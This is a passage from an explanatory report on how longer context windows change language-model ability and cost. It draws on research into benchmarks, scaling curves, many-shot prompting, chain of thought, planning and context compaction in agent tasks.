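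Testing only retrieval leads to estimates that are too high, and a broader benchmark doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Eight of RULER's 13 tasks are versions of the needle test. A model that got 100% on those and only 40% on the other five would still have an average of

(8 × 100 + 5 × 40) / 13 ≈ 77%

Someone who needs a model to trace and count should look at the scores for those tasks, not at the average.

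A model may also have seen the material in training. It can answer many questions about *War and Peace* without reading the copy in its context window. ∞Bench, a benchmark with questions about novels, replaces the names of the main characters to make answering from memory harder, as Mai and Attia explain. A more direct check is to ask the questions without the document. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56% with no documents. If it had scored 60% with a long document, the document would have added only four percentage points.

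Familiarity with a test's format can have the same effect even if every question is new. StateBench presents the same sequence of changes in six ways, including as computer code and as edits to a spreadsheet. On variables that were set only once, small open models were nearly perfect when the text looked like a RULER task and close to chance when it looked like a spreadsheet. Models with 7 billion parameters also handled longer sequences better in the RULER format. The published results for these open models use each model's best format, so they show performance under favourable conditions. The spreadsheet score is more relevant for an agent that will manage a company's accounts.

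## Estimating the return to a longer context with all else fixed

A longer context usually helps when everything else stays the same, but the gain is much less than proportional. In one published test, giving GPT-5 mini 64 times as many examples in its prompt raised its accuracy by a factor of only 1.08, a return exponent of about 0.02. Training a small model on longer stretches of text can make it worse at short tasks.

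### What changes along with the window

As the comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-6 Astra showed, training data and reasoning training usually change along with the context window. Model size and tools usually change too. Larger models tend to get more out of the same text, and a model that can search a folder doesn't need the whole folder in its context. Any of these changes can raise a model's score on a memory test.

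In *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023) took Meta's Llama 2 models, which had a window of about 4,000 tokens, and trained them on another 400 billion tokens in sequences of 16,384 or 32,768. The largest model's score on maths problems rose from 35.2% to 41.3%, but these problems fit in the old window, so the longer window can't explain the gain. Xiong and colleagues attribute it to the extra computation and to knowledge in the new training texts.

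Someone who compared the old and new models only on long documents would have credited this general improvement to the larger memory. Asking both models short questions as well is an easy way to check for it.

### Three ways to isolate memory

The simplest design caps how much text a single model can see, as Belcak and colleagues did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Xiong and colleagues also did this by cutting prompts to different maximum lengths, and scores on long documents rose with each increase in the maximum. This design measures how much the existing model gains from a longer context, but not how well the model would do if its developers had trained it for short contexts from the start.

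A longer prompt also contains more information, and a control prompt with irrelevant text of the same length can separate the effect of the information from the effect of the length. Suppose a model scores 60% on a bare question, 55% after 20,000 tokens of irrelevant text and 70% after 20,000 tokens of useful text. The net gain is ten points, but the information adds 15 and the extra length lowers the score by five. Du and colleagues' experiments with padding suggest that the loss from length can be large.

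The design that needs the most computation is to train several models that are identical except for the context window. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) did this from scratch with small models in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) used less computation by comparing 12 variants of two Llama 2 models, with windows from about 4,000 to 131,000 tokens. Extending the window added less than 0.2% to the original model's training computation, which left little room for the model to improve in other ways.

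*Context Scaling* (2026) calls for more work in which researchers vary the context while matching the model and data budgets. So far, the field has curves for particular uses of context but no general law.

### Prediction error falls towards a floor

Training teaches a language model to predict the next token. The standard measure of error is the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Xiong and colleagues found that the loss falls with context length as

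L(c) = (α / c)^β + γ

- L(c) is the loss when the model can see c tokens.
- α sets the scale. It is the length at which the first term equals 1.
- β sets how quickly the first term shrinks as the context grows.
- γ is the floor, the loss that would remain however long the context was.

For the largest model, 2^−β was about 0.7, so β was about 0.51. Each doubling of the context therefore removed about 30% of the gap between the loss and the floor.

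To see what this means in practice, suppose the floor is 1.50 and the loss at 1,000 tokens is 1.70. Five doublings, to 32,000 tokens, bring the loss down to 1.534. Another five, to about a million tokens, bring it down to 1.506. The first five doublings reduce the loss by 0.166 and the next five by only 0.028. (Xiong and colleagues fitted the curve up to 32,768 tokens, so the last step is an extrapolation.)

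The floor also makes the exponent depend on whether we measure the total loss or only the loss above the floor. The loss above the floor shrinks with an exponent of 0.51, but between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens the total loss in this example shrinks with an exponent of log(1.70 / 1.534) / log 32, or about 0.03.

Part of the floor comes from language itself, since even someone who has read 500 pages of a novel can't be certain of the next word. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) bases its theory on the hypothesis that this unpredictability falls as a power law towards a constant as the context grows. But Xiong and colleagues had to fit a different floor for each size of model, so part of the floor probably reflects what the model failed to learn. Their larger models also had a larger exponent β, so measuring it on a small model may understate the return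 for a large one.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had already reported that a model's loss on a token follows a power law in the token's position in the text. It also contained an early sign that long windows have a drawback. On the first few tokens of a text, modest-sized models trained with a context of eight tokens could beat the largest models trained with 1,024.

The loss is a poor guide to ability, though. *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* (2024) found that two mixtures of training data could produce similar losses but very different skill at retrieving facts from long texts. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict from the sentence they are in. A fall of 0.03 may or may not reflect better prediction of the few tokens that decide a negotiation.

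### More examples in the prompt

Accuracy on actual tasks is more informative. Many researchers measure how it changes as they add more solved examples to the prompt, a technique called many-shot learning. For instance, a bank that wants to sort customer messages might include 1,000 messages, each labeled with the right category. The model's weights don't change, so it learns from the examples only through its context.

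The first results, from 2024, were encouraging. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, each doubling of the number of examples added about the same number of points to Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on nine of ten data sets. GPT-4o improved less steadily. *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* found that more examples helped Gemini with tasks that mostly require knowledge but not with some that require reasoning. For instance, they didn't help it follow seven objects as they change hands, a task much like the swaps that newer models failed to track in StateBench.

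Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, looked at reasoning more closely by giving models worked solutions as examples. Older models without reasoning training often got worse as the number of solutions grew. Models with reasoning training did better, but not consistently:

| Model and task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, number theory | 89.6% | 91.1% | 88.6% | 91.5% |
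| GPT-5.2, geometry | 76.0% | 74.7% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.2, detective stories | 80.5% | 82.5% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, geometry | 66.2% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, detective stories | 76.0% | 74.0% | 70.8% | 72.7% |

Only GPT-5.2's score on detective stories rose at every step. On geometry, the order of the examples mattered more than their number. When Chung and colleagues arranged 16 examples so that each led smoothly to the next, GPT-5.2 scored 81.2%, compared with 75.8% for 128 examples in the original order.

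They also ran a control that kept every question and final answer but replaced all the worked solutions with a copy of the first one. With 128 examples, this lowered Qwen3-14B's geometry score from 73.1% to 70.6% and the smaller Qwen3-8B's from 67.0% to 65.8%. Chung and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learn procedures from the solutions. It may be, but the smaller model kept most of its gain when the solutions were replaced. It had scored 57.6% with 16 examples, so it gained about 9 points with the original solutions and about 8 with the copies.

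Examples can be an inefficient way to use memory. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and asked models to work out the new rule from examples. The largest model, Qwen2.5 72B, got 51.3% of questions right after 512 examples. It got 81.7% right with no examples when it didn't have to infer the rule. The smallest models learned nothing from the examples.

Beyond some point, adding examples to the prompt often makes a model perform worse. In *AdapShot* (2026), the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on science questions fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512, and the best number of examples varied widely between models and tasks. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports a sharp drop in performance above about 900 examples. Three examples in the prompt worked as well as training the model on 5,000, but adding more to the prompt made it worse, whereas further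 training kept improving it.

### Working out a return exponent

*MachineLearningLM* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores over a wide enough range to estimate the exponent. The prompt contains labeled rows of a table, where a label might be whether a customer left a company, and the model has to label new rows. Dong and colleagues removed the column names so that the models couldn't rely on background knowledge. For comparison, they gave the same rows to a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees.

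| Examples | GPT-5 mini | o3-mini | Qwen 7B | Qwen 7B after extra training | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57.8% | 57.0% | 51.8% | 58.4% | 59.1% |
| 16 | 60.0% | 58.6% | 53.9% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| 64 | 60.4% | 59.6% | 57.2% | 70.0% | 71.4% |
| 512 | 62.5% | 58.8% | 60.1% | 75.3% | 77.7% |

Each example takes up roughly the same number of tokens, so we can use the number of examples as the measure of memory. For GPT-5 mini,

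b = log(62.5 / 57.8) / log(512 / 8) ≈ 0.019

The same calculation gives 0.007 for o3-mini, 0.036 for Qwen 7B, 0.061 for Qwen 7B after extra training and 0.066 for the random forest.

The random forest's results show that the extra examples contained a lot of useful information. GPT-5 mini had the same information in its context but used little of it. Extra training on about three million artificial tables taught Qwen 7B to use the examples nearly as well as the random forest did. The return exponent therefore depends on the model and the task, and better training can raise it even if the context window stays the same length.

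The exponent also depends heavily on the range. For GPT-5 mini, it comes out as:

- 0.054 from 8 to 16 examples
- 0.005 from 16 to 64 examples
- 0.016 from 64 to 512 examples

Extrapolating from the first two scores gives 57.8 × 64^0.054, or about 72%, at 512 examples. The actual score was 62.5%. For o3-mini, the exponent from 64 to 512 examples is slightly negative.

A ceiling on the score causes a different problem. GPT-5.2 got 89.6% of the number theory questions right with 16 examples. Even if it had got every question right with 128, the exponent would have been only log(100 / 89.6) / log 8, or 0.053, so the test could not have shown a larger return. Its actual rise to 91.5% gives an exponent of 0.010. Measured by the fall in errors, from 10.4% to 8.5%, the exponent is about 0.09. Neither figure is reliable, because the score moved up and down between steps by more than the overall rise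 of 1.9 points.

Points a model could get by guessing also distort the estimate. Suppose always choosing the most common label would score 50% on Dong and colleagues' tables. GPT-5 mini's score above guessing would then rise from 7.8 to 12.5 points, and b would be 0.11 instead of 0.019. The safest approach is to use a test on which scores start well above guessing and end well below 100%, and to publish the whole curve.

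Montgomery and colleagues fit a curve that allows for the ceiling. They tested their 12 models with up to 511 examples on arithmetic, common sense and translation. The curve multiplies one term for training computation by another for prompt length, with a penalty if the prompt exceeds the window. The term for prompt length is

1 − exp(−x), where x = B(n / n₀)^β

Here n is the length of the prompt, and B, n₀ and β are constants fitted to each task. When the prompt is short, the term is close to x, so β is the return exponent. As the term approaches its maximum of 1, the exponent at that point falls to βx / (eˣ − 1). For arithmetic, β was 0.56:

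| Value of x | Share of the maximum reached | Return exponent at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Close to 0% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.09 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.02 |

For translation, β was 2.97, but the model gets almost all the benefit from the first few examples. Someone who measured only the very start of that curve would wrongly conclude that ability grows with nearly the cube of memory.

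A curve fitted only to prompts of up to 10,000 tokens predicted the arithmetic results on longer prompts with an average error of 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence for the curve's shape, but its constants come from two models released in 2023, so they can't support a forecast about current models.

### Training on longer windows

Capping a model's context or adding examples changes the text available to it during use, but Uzunoglu and colleagues changed the context window during training. They trained models with 20 million, 55 million, 259 million and 750 million parameters, using windows from 512 to 32,768 tokens, each window twice as long as the last. Every model was trained on 10 billion tokens, made up of four passes through a collection of long books from Project Gutenberg. Models of the same size also had the same starting weights, number of updates and training settings.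 They repeated each run with three to five random seeds.

They then tested the models on three kinds of task with no added context. Scores on language understanding and on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge peaked at a training window of about 2,048 tokens. The models predicted ordinary text best at about 8,192 tokens. Performance got worse beyond these points for all four model sizes, and two other methods of encoding a token's position gave the same pattern.

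To test whether long sequences are harder to train on, Uzunoglu and colleagues repeated the experiment for the two smallest sizes with windows stitched together from unrelated 512-token passages. The loss then stayed almost flat as the window grew, so both the early improvement and the later decline required long, coherent text and can't be explained by sequence length alone.

Their explanation is that a model can reduce its training error either by storing information in its weights or by learning to read it from its context. If a novel mentions on page 3 that a character is a doctor, a model with page 3 in its context gains less from learning the general clues that would identify a doctor on page 40. It then does worse on a short question, which has no earlier text to rely on.

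A model with a longer context window can ignore the extra text and do what a model with a shorter window does. The minimum amount of information its weights must hold to reach a given error rate therefore can't increase as the window grows. This doesn't show that training will produce a model that stores less.

Some of the evidence for this comes from inside the models. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and earlier research associates the feed-forward part with stored facts. As the training window grew, the pressure to change the weights shifted from the feed-forward parts towards attention. In a separate experiment with artificial tasks, the models came to depend on examples in the context when learning to flip binary digits or rearrange strings, but not when learning arithmetic modulo 10. Uzunoglu and colleagues think this dependence arises only when reading the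 context is the easier solution.

They also fine-tuned existing Qwen3 models, meaning that they gave them further training on a narrower task. The task was answering questions on law, health, economics and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, and the researchers varied how many were relevant. These are the results for the largest model, with 14 billion parameters:

| Documents during fine-tuning | Score with no documents | Score with helpful documents | Score with misleading documents |
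|---|---|---|---|
| 8 irrelevant | 64.7% | 86.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 relevant, 4 irrelevant | 62.3% | 89.8% | 30.2% |
| 8 relevant | 58.4% | 89.8% | 28.5% |

Fine-tuning with helpful documents raised the model's score by 3.5 points when the test included such documents, but lowered it by 6.3 points when the test included none and by 14.5 when the documents were misleading. An unfamiliar format doesn't explain the loss, because the fine-tuned model still scored only 58.2% when the test included eight irrelevant documents.

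Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the mechanism directly by fine-tuning only the attention parts or only the feed-forward parts of some smaller models. At 4 billion parameters, the model with tuned attention scored 2.2 points higher than the model with tuned feed-forward parts on helpful documents and 12 points lower on misleading ones.

The fine-tuning experiment is weak evidence about the effect of length, because each "document" was a single sentence and all eight totaled about 200 tokens. During fine-tuning, the relevant documents always supported the right answer, so it made sense for the model to learn to rely on them. Including some misleading documents might have prevented much of the damage.

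The experiment on training windows can also be read more simply, as showing that long windows hurt performance on short tasks. The test questions were short, averaging 65 tokens for multiple choice and 135 for language understanding. In all five groups of tests that Uzunoglu and colleagues compared, the best training window was 15 to 32 times the average length of the test text. The experiment doesn't show that models trained on long windows do worse on long tasks, where a longer window should help, and it doesn't contradict Xiong and colleagues' curve.

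The models were also very small. The largest had less than a ninetieth of the parameters of the largest Llama 2. Uzunoglu and colleagues say that the peak could move with more parameters, data or computation. Developers also commonly train on short sequences first and lengthen them later, which may avoid part of the problem. But some larger models show a similar pattern. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared long-window and short-window versions of Phi-3 and OLMo 3, with up to 32 billion parameters, on standard short tests. The long-window versions did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons, despite more training. The two versions differ in more than the window, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

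### What a longer context costs

The controlled runs used the same amount of text but different amounts of computation. Training the 259-million-parameter model took 27.9 hours of processor time with a window of 512 tokens and 83.4 hours with one of 32,768. With equal computation, the models with long windows would have done even worse on short tasks.

Using a long context is expensive too. To generate each token, a model usually has to go through stored data for all the earlier ones. These data also take up memory on the chip, which leaves room for fewer users at once. Belcak and colleagues measured how much it cost to generate a token on rented processors with context windows of 16,000 and 256,000 tokens:

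| Model | Increase in cost per token | Cost exponent |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 3.6 times | 0.46 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5.6 times | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 7 times | 0.70 |

The cost exponent is calculated with the same formula as the return exponent, using cost in place of ability. All three cost exponents are far above the return exponent of 0.061 that Qwen 7B reached after its extra training. With b = 0.061, 16 times as much context gives about 1.18 times the ability, for 3.6 to 7 times the cost per token. The comparison is rough because the accuracy and cost figures come from different models and tasks. Still, the same money would pay for several attempts with a short context, which may be better value when someone can check which attempt is right.

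## Testing planning and long tasks as memory grows

The strongest models perform almost as well on long tasks when researchers cap their context at 16,000 tokens, as long as the models can write summaries and reread files. Some weaker models do much worse under the same cap. In planning tests, how a model uses its memory has mattered more than the size of that memory.

### Three jobs for memory

Suppose an AI agent has to move a company's records into a new database. Memory could help it in different ways:

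- Looking ahead. The agent notices that deleting the old customer numbers on Monday would make it impossible to match the invoices on Wednesday.
- Carrying out many steps. It converts 400 tables, and an error in any one of them spoils the result.
- Keeping to a plan. At table 300, it still remembers that it decided to leave the payroll until last.

An evaluator can't tell from a single score for the whole job which of these improved. The size of the context window is also easy to confuse with the number of steps in a task, or with whether a system keeps information between steps or sessions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes the three. An agent with a short context can finish a very long task if it summarises its progress, and even a model with a million-token window retains nothing the next day if every session starts blank.

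Chen and colleagues add that the harness often limits an agent more than the model does. The harness is the software that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and stores its notes. A fair test of memory must therefore keep the rest of the harness the same.

### Why written reasoning works as memory

Language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many operations the model can do in sequence before it produces its next token, however long the question is.

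When someone repeatedly swaps two of five cups, each swap acts on the result of the one before. If a widely believed conjecture is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can work out the final order for every number of swaps. But if the model writes down the order after each swap, it needs only the last order it wrote and the next swap to work out the new one. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes such intermediate tokens as a way around the architecture's lack of memory that can change during a computation.

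In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much computational power chain of thought adds. The table shows what a transformer can compute on an input of n tokens, assuming standard conjectures hold.

| Reasoning steps before the answer | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that very shallow circuits can solve |
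| About log n | Little more, and still not finding out whether a route connects two points in a one-way network |
| About n | Following any system with a fixed number of states, such as the five cups |
| About n² | The route problem as well |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10 and n² is a million, which would fill the longest context windows at the leading laboratories. These results describe what a transformer could compute with ideal weights, which training may not find.

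The extra power comes from what the model writes, not just from the extra tokens. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) considers models that produce meaningless filler, such as dots, before answering. Filler gives a model more room for parallel computation, but in theory even a very long row of dots leaves it in the same computational class as a model that answers at once. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) tested a small Qwen model on two artificial tasks and found that reasoning tokens store intermediate values much as variables do in a program.

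Early proofs that transformers are Turing complete relied on keeping every step in the context window, so the window had to grow with the running time. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that the window only has to grow with the space a task needs, which is the amount of information the model must hold at any one moment. For example, counting to a million takes a million steps but only seven digits of space.

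Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, proved a similar result for models that regularly replace their reasoning with a summary. They then trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by trying a digit, continuing, and backing up after a contradiction. A hard puzzle can take many attempts, but the grid has only 81 cells. With summaries, small models reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept all their reasoning failed beyond a certain context length, although larger models handled longer contexts.

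A model can also do some of this work internally instead of writing it out. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a construction in which a model runs several internal steps for each token it writes. With ten steps per token, the construction needs a tenth of the context window and a tenth of the written reasoning. A short context therefore doesn't prove that a system is doing little work.

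### How accuracy per step limits a task

Errors accumulate over the steps of a task as they do over updates to a variable. If an agent never corrects a mistake, its chance of finishing n steps is again pⁿ, where p is its accuracy per step.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | 7 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 69 |
| 0.995 | 61% | 138 |
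| 0.999 | 90% | 693 |

Halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task that an agent can finish with a 50% success rate, so the return exponent depends heavily on whether it is measured by accuracy per step or by task length. If quadrupling the memory raises accuracy per step from 0.99 to 0.995, the exponent is log(0.995 / 0.99) / log 4, or about 0.004, for accuracy per step and log 2 / log 4, or 0.5, for task length. A tiny accuracy gain on short questions can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish, and a small loss from a cluttered context can shorten them just as much.

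Real agents do correct some of their mistakes, for instance when a program they have written fails its tests. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, prove a bound for this case. If an agent goes wrong with probability ε at each step and recovers with probability at most c, then after a very long run its chance of being wrong is at least

ε / (c + ε)

If an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, and a 9% chance of recovering at each step after an error, it will be in an error state about 10% of the time in the long run. Without recovery, it would be certain to fail eventually. Memory could help the agent recover by preserving what it needs to notice a mistake, such as the original requirements.

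### Looking ahead

An agent that always picks the option that looks best now can end up worse off later. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, using questions that an agent answers by following links through a network of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. Every question came with a part of the network that contained a correct path, so missing information could not explain a failure.

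The paper compares four ways of choosing the next link. The single-step method takes the link with the best immediate score. Beam search keeps several of the best-looking partial paths. Lookahead simulates a little of what follows each link. FLARE, the paper's own method, simulates many paths about three links deep and uses the outcomes to rescore the first choice. It then follows one link and plans again.

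| Method | Took a trap at the first step | Recovered after its first error | Accuracy on one question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 71.8% |

Beam search keeps more paths in memory than the single-step method, but it fell into the trap more often. Keeping more candidates doesn't help much if the agent still ranks them by how good they look now. The methods did about equally well when Wang and colleagues forced a correct first step, and all of them failed when the team forced the trap.

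The FLARE experiments also tested a form of memory directly. FLARE stores the scores of paths it has already simulated and reuses them for similar paths. Removing this store barely changed accuracy, which fell from 74.9% to 74.6%, but raised the number of tokens from 21,000 to 34,000. When limited to about the original number of tokens, the version without the store scored 72.7%. The memory mostly saved tokens, which the agent could then use to look further ahead.

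The models tested were Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and their relatives. The single-step method poorly represents a current model that writes out and compares several options before it acts. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, FLARE completed 77.8% of tasks, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting completed 77.4%. Ordinary reasoning text may therefore provide much of the benefit of explicit lookahead.

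An agent that plans by writing out possible paths fills its context window with that text. Suppose there are five options at each step and each path takes 50 tokens to write out. Looking three steps ahead means 5³ = 125 paths, or 6,250 tokens, and looking six steps ahead means 15,625 paths, or about 780,000 tokens. Each further step multiplies the text by five, so ten times the memory allows only about 1.4 more steps (log 10 / log 5). An agent can avoid this growth by discarding bad options early or by exploring one path at a time and keeping only the best result, and both methods depend more on good judgement than on a large window.

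### Planning with only one instruction in view

Futuhi and Sturtevant took this idea to an extreme. Their system keeps the full list of instructions in an external store, which they call a structured context window. The model receives one instruction at a time, writes any new instructions and actions, then specifies which instruction to read next.

The Tower of Hanoi shows that a planner may need little memory to carry out a long plan. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. To move 20 disks, the planner moves 19 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the 19 back onto it. The planner replaces each instruction to move a stack with three simpler ones until the next instruction moves a single disk. The solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, but the planner never has to hold more than 39 instructions in memory at once.

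A small transformer, trained from scratch on 85% of the distinct instructions, solved every puzzle from 1 to 20 disks when it always read the top instruction of the store. An earlier version, which also had to calculate the address of the next instruction, solved 92% of puzzles with up to 15 disks when 5% of the instructions were missing from its training, and 41% when half were missing. Most of its failures came from errors in calculating addresses.

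A million correct moves are compatible with the table of accuracy per step because the errors here are not independent. If they were, even a 50% chance of success would require fewer than one error per 1.5 million moves. Each instruction specifies how many disks to move, from which peg and to which other peg, so there are only 20 × 6 = 120 possible instructions. A model that has learned all of them and always gives the same answer to the same instruction can continue indefinitely. Keeping the input short meant that the same inputs recurred, whereas with a full history every input would have been new.

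Futuhi and Sturtevant also had a model search 450 combinations of maze and goal, and it failed on one. They compared it with Qwen3.5-9B, a general model about 778 times as large, which solved none. But Qwen failed even when it used the same external store, so the store can't explain the difference on its own. The small model's training on exactly these steps probably explains much of it. The results lack a comparison with the same small model, trained the same way, reading its full history.

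Their theorem predicts that it would do worse, with the error rate per step climbing towards that of random guessing as irrelevant text builds up. That fits Du and colleagues' finding that padding alone lowers scores, but the theorem concerns endless runs and gives no figure for a real model at 100,000 tokens. The training examples also spelled out known methods for solving the puzzles, and nobody has such a method for planning a merger.

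### Keeping to a plan made earlier

In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) asked how long a written plan keeps influencing the agent that wrote it. They had Llama-3.1-70B write a plan early in each of 80 ALFWorld tasks. They then replayed each run with the request for a plan and the model's reply removed, and compared the model's internal state before each action in the two versions, using a measure on which 0 means the states are the same.

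The difference between the versions with and without the plan was 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second. This drop doesn't show that the model forgot the plan. After one action, both versions contain a step that the plan led to, so the version without the plan still reflects part of it. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B with written reasoning, the difference instead grew over time, to about 0.13.

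A separate experiment on actual forgetting is more useful to an evaluator. Mehta and Datta ran Llama-3.1-70B 150 times under each of four conditions:

| What stayed in the context | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
| Instructions and the four latest messages | 22.0% |
| The same, plus the plan | 20.7% |
| The same, plus reminders when a detector called for one | 24.7% |

Keeping the plan didn't help. An agent looking for a mug has to know which cupboards it has already opened, and a plan written at the start can't contain that. Another test repeatedly put the plan back into the context, and the results differed by at most one task out of 30.

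The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. Mehta and Datta kept only the totals for each condition, so they could not calculate margins of error that account for repeated runs of the same tasks. The conditions also left different amounts of text in view. Still, the gap between 22% and 56.7% is large. It came from deleting history without replacing it, so it may not hold when the model writes a replacement.

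### Long tasks with a short context

Belcak and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They compared three ways of managing an agent's history:

- Full history. Every action and result stays in the context until the task ends.
- Compaction at a threshold. When the context reaches, say, 12,000 tokens, the model summarises the state of the work. A new conversation then starts from the original task and the summary.
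- Compaction after every action. The model sees the task and the current summary, takes one action, sees the result and rewrites the summary. The harness discards everything else.

They ran the first two on six sets of long tasks, with several caps on the context. The table compares the full history against a cap of 16,000 tokens and compaction at 12,000.

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, full history | With the cap | GPT-5.6 Sol, full history | With the cap |
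|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs in Python (SWE-bench Verified) | 70.0% | 68.8% | 84.4% | 84.6% |
| Software repairs in nine other languages | 66.3% | 64.3% | 79.3% | 77.7% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 47.2% | 48.3% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| Questions that combine several Wikipedia articles (FRAMES) | 81.0% | 79.6% | 90.2% | 87.1% |
| Tool use over many turns | 62.0% | 61.5% | 39.5% | 39.0% |
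| Customer service with a simulated user | 79.3% | 79.3% | 73.9% | 74.5% |

The average loss was about 0.7 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all 22 combinations of tasks and caps, the change ranged from −3.7 to +5.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and from −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The largest gain, 5.6 points, represents only five of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench.

FRAMES is the exception to the general pattern, as both models did worse on it under every cap. All the comparisons for a model use the same full-history run, so if that run was lucky, it could account for part of the drop. But it's also plausible that the caps hurt performance, because a fact from the first article may not look important until the agent has read the fifth.

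Belcak and colleagues found that ordinary summaries gave too much weight to whatever had come up often. The best summaries were more like a briefing for a colleague taking over. They included the task almost word for word, what the agent was doing and meant to do next, the plan, the conditions for finishing, and pointers to the relevant files. The bare plan that failed to help in Mehta and Datta's experiment contained far less.

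Compaction also raised costs at standard prices. Capping GPT-5.6 Sol at 16,000 tokens increased the cost of the 500 Python repairs from $168 to $203, because the model wrote more and processed more new text. Belcak and colleagues estimate that the cost would be $41 if the provider passed on the savings from serving short contexts.

### What the capped runs imply for the return exponent

Compaction after every action gives the widest range of context lengths. For GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Verified, the scores and longest contexts given earlier (here in thousands of tokens) lead to a return exponent of

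b = log(84.4 / 82.4) / log(173 / 15) ≈ 0.01

For Claude Opus 4.5, the score rose from 70.0% to 70.2%, so b is very slightly negative.

But the longest context comes from a single unusual task. The median context fell only from 18,000 tokens to 7,000, which gives an exponent of about 0.025. If we use the rise in failures instead, from 15.6% to 17.6%, the exponent is about 0.05 with the longest contexts and 0.13 with the medians. The estimates are also uncertain because of chance. If we treat the two runs as separate samples of 500 tasks, the two-point gap has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, and the first exponent, calculated from the longest contexts, could lie anywhere from −0.01 to 0.03.

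Half of the repairs needed no more than 18,000 tokens even with the full history, so a long window had little chance to help with them. Chen and colleagues also point to evidence that some reported SWE-bench successes reflect weak tests or leaks into the training data, and a model needs little context to write a repair it memorized in training.

Results for five smaller models with downloadable weights look quite different. These are their scores on the same 500 repairs:

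| Model | 16,000 cap | 32,000 cap | 48,000 cap | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 67.8% | 73.2% | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 65.0% | 68.2% | 69.4% | 68.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.0% | 65.8% | 65.0% | 65.2% |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 56.6% | 64.6% | 66.8% | 70.0% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 3.6% | 40.4% | 49.2% | 53.0% |

Qwen 3 Coder Next writes so much that, under the tightest cap, it had little room for useful work between summaries. Its return exponent is about 3.5 between caps of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens and about 0.5 between 32,000 and 48,000. MiniMax M2.7's exponent is close to zero above 32,000. More memory helped these models a great deal below some minimum and much less above it. That minimum depended on how many tokens a model uses to do its work, so better training could lower it without changing the context window.

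### Long documents

An agent can also keep its context short when a task comes with a long text. Belcak and colleagues stored the documents as files and let the models search them. For one question, the model had to translate a sentence from Kalamang, a language of Indonesia, using a grammar of about a million characters. It searched the grammar for a word from the sentence and read the 36 lines around a match.

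| Test | Claude Opus 4.5, whole text | Searching, 16,000 cap | GPT-5.6 Sol, whole text | Searching, 16,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0% | 67.6% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| LOONG (reports, legal cases and papers) | 70.1% | 79.3% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| AA-LCR | 65.0% | 84.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| RULER | 62.5% | 95.7% | 65.5% | 96.4% |

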